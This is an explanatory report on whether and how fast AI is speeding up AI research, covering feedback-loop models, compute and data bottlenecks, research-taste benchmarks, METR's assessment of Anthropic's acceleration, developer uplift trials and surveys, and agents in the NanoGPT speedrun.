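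Suppose an improvement in AI could make later research 3% more productive, but only half of this gain survives testing and ends up in the next model. If the improvement also makes further progress 2% harder, the reproduction number is 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75, and its effects fade over successive models. If 80% of the gain survives, the number is 1.2 and the effects grow. A company could therefore raise the number above 1 by testing and adopting AI's ideas more effectively, without a more capable model.

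In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress but doesn't change the reproduction number. The extra research brings improvements sooner but also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Fast progress is therefore not proof that AI is driving its own acceleration. A lack of visible acceleration doesn't rule it out either, because the effects of a reproduction number just above 1 can be too slow to notice at first.

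The time it takes to develop a new model also limits the speed. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and an improvement takes half a year to benefit further research, its effects can grow by at most about 44% a year, however much research the company does in the meantime. As research gets harder, the reproduction number can fall below 1, which ends the acceleration but leaves the gains in place. A new research approach could later raise it again.

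Burtsev then extends the model to several developers that learn from one another. For example, three companies might each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own. If an improvement at one company also has an effect of 0.25 at each of the other two, its total effect is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1. The field as a whole is then above the threshold, even though each company on its own is below it. Measuring the feedback inside each company separately would miss this.

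In one of Burtsev's simulations, three open developers that share a lot go from human-level to far superhuman AI in 2.8 years. Three closed companies take 6.1 years, even though they put in more research effort and the leading one starts exactly at the threshold. Burtsev chose these inputs to show how the mechanism works, so the durations are not forecasts.

The direction in which improvements spread matters as much as how many spread. If followers copy the leader but the leader learns nothing from them, there is no loop between the companies, and the field's reproduction number is that of its strongest member, which is 0.6 in the example above. Such copying may explain why followers catch up within months, but it can't push the field over the threshold. To cross it, followers have to find their own improvements and the leader has to adopt them. DeepSeek and other developers of open-weight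 models publish some of their methods, so leading companies can learn from them, but nobody has measured how much this speeds up the leaders' research.

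## What could hold back AI research done by AI?

The conditions for self-sustaining acceleration assume that research effort grows whenever AI gets better. But AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, good judgement about what to test, improvements they can find, and data to train on. A shortage of any of these could weaken the feedback loop.

### Computing power for experiments

A company that doubled its AI researchers without adding chips for experiments would have twice as many ideas and no more capacity to test them. The researchers could partly make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully or by trying ideas on small models first. How far this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute. Economists often represent it with a CES function, which stands for constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights, research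 effort is

*R* = [½*L*^*ρ* + ½*E*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *L* is human and AI labour, *E* is experimental compute, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between them. Both inputs start at 1, then labour rises 100-fold while compute stays fixed. If *σ* is 0.5, then *ρ* is −1 and effort is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. If *σ* is 2, then *ρ* is 0.5 and effort is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. If *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *E*, which gives 10.

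| Elasticity *σ* | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If *σ* is below 1, effort has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers the company runs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's warning that any acceleration would then last only until compute became the bottleneck. Epoch AI added that it knew of no good estimate of *σ* for AI research.

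In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out how *σ* changes the condition for acceleration on fixed chips. If *σ* is above 1, the return to research, *r*, only has to exceed 1, as in the simple model. If *σ* is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research effort has to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, so *r* would have to exceed 3, and all their central estimates of *r* are lower. If *σ* is below 1, acceleration can't sustain itself unless ideas become easier to find over time. But if ideas did become easier to find, a constant number of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

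Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company buys more of it per employee. If compute's share of the budget rises as a result, compute is a good substitute for labour. They estimated *σ* at 2.58 (standard error 0.34) using raw compute, but at −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when they counted near-frontier experiments instead. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the second estimate is consistent with zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

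The answers are opposite because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Calculations became much cheaper between 2014 and 2024, and companies bought vastly more of them. But leading models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so an experiment on a model nearly as large as the leading ones became more expensive relative to salaries. Companies kept paying for such experiments, as one would expect if researchers can't do without them.

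Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the estimate based on it could be badly wrong. The raw-compute estimate falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different measure of compute prices.

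The history of AI gives some evidence against a very low *σ* for raw compute. For more than a decade, training compute has grown much faster than research staff. If *σ* were 0.5, a shortage of researchers should have made most of the extra compute useless long ago. This argument doesn't rule out a low *σ* for frontier experiments, because those experiments grew along with the models.

Eth and Davidson accept that fixed compute would slow progress but think AI researchers could find ways around it. One way is to reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability. But a company that uses the gain to build a stronger leading model can run no more frontier experiments than before, so to run more it would have to stop enlarging its models for a while. Small experiments may also miss the most valuable ideas. Josephson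 (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, finds that the improvements that help most at large scale need the most compute to discover and confirm, which fits the evidence that some efficiency gains depend on scale.

Some delays would remain even with plenty of chips. Training a new generation of models can take months, and researchers often need one result before they can plan the next test. Ho and Whitfill point out that the Jones model leaves out these delays, so it predicts that an unlimited supply of researchers would produce unlimited progress almost immediately.

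Experiments could give better estimates than old company accounts. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. They also propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure *σ*. But few organisations have enough compute to run a test at the scale of a leading training run. For now, compute may not be holding leading AI companies back much, since METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic in late 2026.

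### Research judgement

AI researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to choose worthwhile problems, design experiments and interpret the results. If AI lacks taste, people must do this work, and in Tadepalli's model the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. Taste also affects how much a shortage of compute holds back research, because a researcher who picks the right experiments needs to run fewer of them.

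*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design and interpret experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Every run uses the same coding agent, so the model's own coding skill makes little difference. Each run gets up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem serves as the baseline.

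A model scores a compute multiplier of 2 if it needs 20 hours of computing to reach a result for which the expert needs 40. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled about every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0).

The quality of the models' final results has not improved at an increasing rate in the same way. Measured against the expert's result, it has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. This may be because scores rise slowly towards the end of a typical run, so a slightly better choice of experiments can save many hours without producing a much better result. The models have clearly become faster at matching good human work, but there is less evidence that they are getting better at surpassing it.

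Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had a model compare 540 of the final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs with published research, and it found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to produce one. Models may be catching up on smaller changes, since submissions that altered the structure of a known method were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol but more common afterwards.

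Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Models also depend on having a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

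TasteVal gives models the problem, so it doesn't test whether they can choose one. That ability is harder to measure because the value of a research question often becomes clear only years later. Anthropic built a benchmark from safety researchers' preferences between 92 pairs of research proposals, but it estimates that other researchers agree with those preferences only 77% of the time. It is easier to compare how well models and people choose the next step in a project. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic found that judges preferred Claude Mythos's proposed step to the human researcher's in 60% of cases, up from 50% for Claude Opus 4.7.

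Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into Cunningham and colleagues' model to see how better taste would affect the feedback loop. At the recent rate, each extra ECI point makes experimental compute about 15% more productive. If AI directed all research, that gain would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would be enough only under the more favourable assumptions, and under none of them if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

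Their rate also makes a large difference in the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model that treats taste as a separate input. It raises from 51% to 88% the probability that better taste alone would make progress accelerate. Jaffe and Sherburn call both calculations naive extrapolations. Both calculations assume that the rate measured on one chip also applies to large-scale research, and the one using the AI Futures Model also assumes that choosing problems improves as fast as designing experiments.

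### Improvements within AI's reach

AI could have enough chips and still run out of improvements that it is able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an algorithm to an apple tree. Each apple is a possible improvement. People can reach the whole tree, slowly, while AI agents pick quickly but reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

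*λ* e^(−*r*_H *x*_H − *r*_A *x*_A) + (1 − *λ*) e^(−*r*_H *x*_H)

where *λ* is the share within the agents' reach, *x*_H and *x*_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r*_H and *r*_A are the rates at which they find apples.

Suppose that agents can reach 40% of the improvements and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money (*r*_A = 1 and *r*_H = 0.1 per million dollars). After $3 million, agents alone leave 62% of all improvements unfound, and people alone leave 74%. People overtake the agents at about $5 million, and after $10 million they leave only 37%, compared with 60% for agents. The cheapest plan is to spend the first $1.8 million on agents, which finds five-sixths of the improvements they can reach, and the rest on people.

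In this model, progress jumps when a new AI system is introduced, then returns to the pace set by people until a more capable system arrives. A second copy of the same agent adds little, because it can reach only the apples that the first one has already picked. Most other models predict a lasting speedup, since they treat AI either as extra researchers or as a tool that makes people faster. The two predictions are hard to tell apart in practice, because new AI systems arrive so often that a series of jumps could look like smooth acceleration.

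The examples from early 2026 fit the idea fairly well. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, let an agent tune the training of a small language model for about two days. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Most of them adjusted existing settings. In a public contest to train a model of that kind as quickly as possible, two changes from AI saved about 1.2% and 0.9% of the time, while Muon, a training method devised by people, saved 21%. The improvements AI can find may still be valuable. Google's AlphaEvolve agent achieved a 23% speedup in an important program used to train Gemini.

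Cunningham and Shetty estimated in spring 2026 that agents could advance a well-studied algorithm by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before getting stuck. They call this a loose reading of the evidence, and newer models can probably go further.

Agents that work on AI itself can extend their own reach, meaning how difficult an improvement they can find. Whether this continues depends on how many improvements are just beyond their current reach. Suppose a new model extends AI's reach by 10 points. If the improvements it finds in that new range extend the next model's reach by 12 points, and the pattern continues, progress sustains itself. If they extend it by only 8 points, later gains shrink to 6.4, 5.1 and so on, and the total gain never exceeds 50 points. Nobody has measured how many improvements there are at each level of difficulty. Cunningham and Shetty guess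 that pretraining, where tests are slow and expensive, has relatively few easy ones.

The model leaves out two factors that would help AI progress: people's discoveries may open up new ones for agents to make, and AI also makes people faster. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, so real progress could slow before agents had made every discovery they could.

### Training data

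If better data has driven most of the progress, improving algorithms will help less than efficiency figures suggest. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge argues that companies improve their models largely by paying experts to write questions, sample answers and chains of reasoning for each skill they want. They also buy training environments, such as working copies of popular websites where models can practise tasks. He put the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, at about $1 billion each in 2025. If every new skill needs this kind of preparation, progress will be slow and expensive, which led Millidge to expect human-level AI later than he had before. He says his view comes from experience and gives no detailed evidence.

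Patel and Han's small-scale experiment supports Millidge. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they found that switching from 2019 to 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, while newer model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Most of the data gain came from collecting and filtering web pages better. The web is finite, so these gains can't continue indefinitely. They may also matter less for large models, which can learn from lower-quality text without wasting much of their capacity. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of past progress has a gap, but Fogelson, one of the researchers, says they don't claim that data must fill it, so the gap isn't further evidence for Millidge.

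Better algorithms could reduce the need for data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' argument that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data. If so, data would not become a bottleneck.

AI could also do much of the data work itself. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in data are the kind an automated researcher could find by trial and error. It could train small models on different selections of text and keep the selection that works best. The best model now beats the experts overall on TasteVal, whose problems include choosing pretraining data.

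A training environment is also mostly software, with a simulated setting, a task and a program that checks the result. AI that writes good code can produce many environments, and solving the tasks creates new examples to learn from. This works best for coding and mathematics, as reinforcement learning generally does. For a hospital or a warehouse, someone has to find out what works in the real world before anyone can write a reliable check. Data is therefore more likely to limit broad capabilities than the narrow ones that speed up AI research.

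### Which limits would act first?

Waiting for experiments would slow AI research from the start. If a training run takes three months, adding AI researchers doesn't shorten it, although better algorithms might. Scarce compute would slow research almost as early if extra labour is a poor substitute for it. With an elasticity of substitution (*σ*) of 0.5, the first 10-fold rise in labour already brings 82% of the gain possible from unlimited labour. With *σ* at 0.83, three successive 10-fold rises multiply effort by 2.8, 2.2 and 1.7, so research would speed up considerably before the limit became obvious. Buying more chips would ease the compute shortage, as far as money and electricity allow.

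How much the need for human judgement limits progress depends on how much of the work still needs people. In Tadepalli's model, the remaining tasks would hold progress back early on if AI could do only half of the work, but only after a large burst of progress if it could do 90%.

AI would find the easy improvements first, so progress would come in a burst before the reachable ones ran out. Gains from filtering web text would follow the same pattern. The need for real-world data would slow progress from the start in the fields that depend on it. A few months of rapid progress with a fixed supply of chips would therefore be strong evidence against a strict compute limit, but not against the apple-picking model, which predicts such a burst after each major advance in AI.

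## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI, according to the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November. The finding covers one company, and outsiders can't see most of the data behind it. Evidence from individual programmers, other developers and public records of discoveries is more mixed.

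### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, code output, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

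The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic compares the slopes of two joined lines, as Epoch AI does. Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7-fold speedup Anthropic reported when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to newer, unreleased models that METR included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October. Based on public models alone, thezvi concedes, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos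 and otherwise kept to its old pace.

METR's judgement is less precise than the statistical interval. It would not be surprised by a true speedup of 1.3-fold or 3-fold, and its staff disagreed about the evidence. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, lists reasons the estimate may be too high or too low. The index consists mainly of tasks with checkable answers, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, so a return to normal would look like an acceleration. But some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world usefulness.

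METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It attributes roughly 80% of the speedup to AI, a share that Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* describes as subjective. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of that rise (0.72), the pace without AI would have been about 1.18, so AI would be multiplying Anthropic's pace by about 1.6 (1.9/1.18). If AI caused only half of the rise, the multiplier would be about 1.3.

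Since training compute did not grow faster, better methods and data must have supplied the whole increase. Suppose training compute grows 4-fold a year, efficiency used to grow 3-fold, and the index responds equally to both. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, efficiency must now grow about 28-fold a year, which is three times the old rate on a logarithmic scale. According to uncutnews.ch's translation, METR considered a marked acceleration surprising for much the same reason. Progress depends heavily on compute and research has diminishing returns, so other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably fast.

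### Other possible causes

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the rise. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this argument, because a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and data. Xataka mentions hiring as a possible contributor. But fast growth in these inputs does not by itself explain an acceleration. If Anthropic's staff and experimental compute had doubled every year since 2023, they could have supported a steady pace of progress. They explain the change since October 2025 only if they have grown faster since then or recently become more useful. A breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms would help settle this, but Anthropic removed it from the public version.

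The timing also suggests that AI was not the only cause. METR thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances in Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, and concluded that AI had not helped them significantly. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic admitted that it could not substantiate this publicly. A company's pace can also double without much help from AI. In a comparison of developers by the blogger nostalgebraist, OpenAI's pace on the public ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when AI could do far less research.

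Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR accepts that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that describing what drives the speedup could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

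NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

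Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration set in the company's own safety policy. Five days after METR's report came out, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

### Trials and surveys of individual uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's or team's output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a strict definition for a whole workforce. An uplift of 4 means that a company gains as much from AI as it would if every employee worked four times as fast without AI. That speedup would apply to meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding.

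Randomised trials are the strongest evidence on uplift, because chance decides who uses AI for which task. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's models. Their mistaken belief that AI had saved them time is a more lasting reason to doubt surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

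METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports that the original developers now took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

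The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI could help most, so the measured uplift was probably too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less by refusing to take part. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to report how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. The same trial would be even harder to run now that developers rely more on AI.

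Surveys avoid this problem by asking people to estimate their own uplift. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. METR gives reasons to doubt that the true effect was so large. According to *wunan's Shortform*, heavy users at Anthropic had earlier reported a median uplift of 2-fold and a mean above 3-fold. In the company's March 2026 survey, the median was 4-fold.

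The highest numbers come from informal Slack polls of Anthropic staff. In October 2026, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not translate directly into a faster company. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey behind Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

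The table converts the trial results into uplift, so that a value below 1 means AI slowed people down.

| Evidence | Who took part | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) |
| Second trial, from August 2025 | 10 of the original developers | 1.22 (0.92–1.6) |
| Second trial, from August 2025 | 47 new developers | 1.04 (0.92–1.18) |
| METR's survey, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | 1.4–2 |
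| Anthropic's survey, March 2026 | Anthropic staff | 4 |
| Slack polls, October 2026 | Users of Anthropic's best internal model | About 12 |

Better models explain some of the rise in the table's later figures, but those figures also come from weaker methods and from people who use AI more. An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speedup in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.4-fold at the start of 2026 and 1.6-fold a few months later. Both figures are well below what Anthropic's staff reported.

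People may also be estimating the wrong kind of uplift. METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. Suppose AI cuts the time a researcher needs for an analysis from five days to four. The researcher also uses AI to build an interactive chart in half a day, which would have taken 15 days by hand. Uplift is 1.25-fold on the old task and 30-fold on the new one. But if the chart is barely useful, which is why the researcher never made one before, the value of the work rises by little more than 25%.

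### From merged code to research output

Records of work are less subjective than surveys. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to infer how much more research they produced. In the simplest version of the calculation, a researcher's output is

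*Y* = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1−*β*)

where *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work, and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets *β* at 0.5 and assumes that AI doesn't help with anything except code. Output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

In this version, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1. Kwa also tried other values, and the table shows how much faster people must write code in each case to explain the eightfold increase.

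| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly depends on how well extra code substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel out. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so each hour must produce far more code to reach the same total, whereas if it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding and need a smaller speedup per hour. This cancellation is a coincidence that happens when code output rises about 7.4-fold, and it assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

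A more serious problem is that eight times as many lines of code may not be eight times as much useful code. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, and allowing for that lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI also tends to write longer programs. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote about 1.83 times as many lines per completed task, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. If the same ratio holds at Anthropic, code output adjusted for length has risen only 4.4-fold, and the uplift is about 2.

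Kwa's best guess is about 2.5-fold, but METR colleagues disagree. Nate Rush suggests that AI's code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, and the simple formula would give an uplift of 1.6. A reader of Kwa's post raised a different problem: in product development, AI let the reader's team test more ideas in code, but they found good ones about as often as before. If research works the same way, even useful code may not lead to many more discoveries.

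But AI may also help with reading, planning and interpreting results, which Kwa's calculation leaves out. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

An AI company's research speeds up by less than its researchers' productivity, because research also needs compute. Kwa cites a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If every researcher became 2.83 times as productive and compute stayed the same, research would move 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold increase in productivity. This could explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling the company's pace of progress, even though individual researchers may already have been more than twice as productive.

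### What the companies report

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. By the bottleneck rule, if Claude did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI could therefore double the company's pace only by also helping people with the other 74%. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

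OpenAI attributes only part of its gains in 2026 to automation. Its agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but the company does not expect to have an automated AI researcher until March 2028.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

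Both statements could be true. AI might contribute a great deal to each new model while the remaining problems get harder, so that progress continues at its old pace. AI's contribution may also have grown between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely. Google DeepMind's steady index is evidence that a company can have AI write most of its code without progress visibly speeding up.

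The difference between Google DeepMind and Anthropic could be real, since Anthropic may have better coding agents or use them more effectively. It could also come from the measurements, because each company built its own index from its own tests. METR has not published a comparable assessment of Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The companies also have mixed incentives. Rapid self-improvement may appeal to Anthropic's future shareholders, but it also attracts regulators and triggers obligations under its own safety policy.

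### Are there more discoveries in public?

If AI greatly speeds up research, discoveries should become more frequent, at least in fields where people publish them. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for a change in how often discoveries were made around January 2026, using records from computer security, mathematics and algorithms. This approach captures the combined effect of autonomous AI and AI assistance, and doesn't depend on people's estimates of their own productivity.

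The clearest change was in security. The table shows how many vulnerabilities four organisations disclosed. cURL is a program for transferring data, and OpenSSL is a widely used encryption library.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) |

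AI tools found many of the extra flaws in cURL and OpenSSL, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's disclosures in 2026 are credited to AI. Some of the increase may come from people searching harder, with or without AI, because they fear AI-assisted attacks. Many of the new finds are also minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating. Disclosures grew by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used grew by only 10%. Attacks often come months after a disclosure, though, so this gap may narrow.

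In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the count doesn't measure their value. METR also checked well-known lists of open problems and found three that AI had helped to solve in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. It called this weak evidence of acceleration, because mathematicians solve so few listed problems in a normal year.

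METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven records of progress in algorithms, the area closest to AI research. Better software has added about 50 rating points a year to the chess program Stockfish since 2013, and that rate has not increased. Gurobi, a commercial program for solving optimisation problems, got 13% faster with its 2024 release and 0.6% faster with its 2025 release. METR finds the lack of clear acceleration puzzling because AI has set new records on individual problems at little cost.

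Several explanations are possible. Companies have spent heavily on using AI to find security flaws and may have spent much less on public algorithm contests. Models may also be worse at discovering algorithms than at finding security flaws. Or AI companies may be keeping the most valuable improvements secret. Anthropic's redactions make this plausible, but secrecy can't explain why the open contests have not sped up.

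### AI agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

One of the seven records, the NanoGPT speedrun, tracks a small version of the work that AI companies do. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 speed records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) classifies all the speed records and shows that only four were credited to an AI agent, each together with a person.

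METR rated all four of these contributions as shallow or moderate, and none introduced a new idea. They included a faster way to calculate the loss and a change to the learning rate. One agent discovered that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months. But most recent human contributions were similar, so four examples can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Shallow and moderate improvements also matter a great deal in this contest, since together they made training about 21 times as fast.

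Comparing the cost of finding each improvement would be fairer than counting records. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated from interviews and an AI model's judgement that people spend roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, on each 1% speedup. Most of that time goes into ideas that fail. The record doesn't show how often the agents failed or how much compute they used to achieve their successes. METR (2026) also warns that people are more likely to report AI's successes than its failures, so a list of successes is weak evidence of how much AI accelerates research.

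The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on a related contest, where the aim was to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible by changing only the training method and a few settings. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked for two weeks in May, making about 10,000 training runs. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time.

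That lead did not last. In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, the starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, and Claude Opus 5 closed 54%. Fable 5 needed nearly nine days and had closed only 41% of the gap after the first, so a one-day test would have missed half its progress. The result shows that agents can do a useful part of this research on their own, but people had still found the best method. Some of those people may have used AI, which would make the human record partly an AI achievement too.

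### A person, a company and the field

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure the speedup at different levels. A programmer may write code eight times as fast while the whole job, including planning and review, goes only two or three times as fast. If all of a company's researchers work that much faster, they still have to wait for chips, so the company's research speeds up by less.

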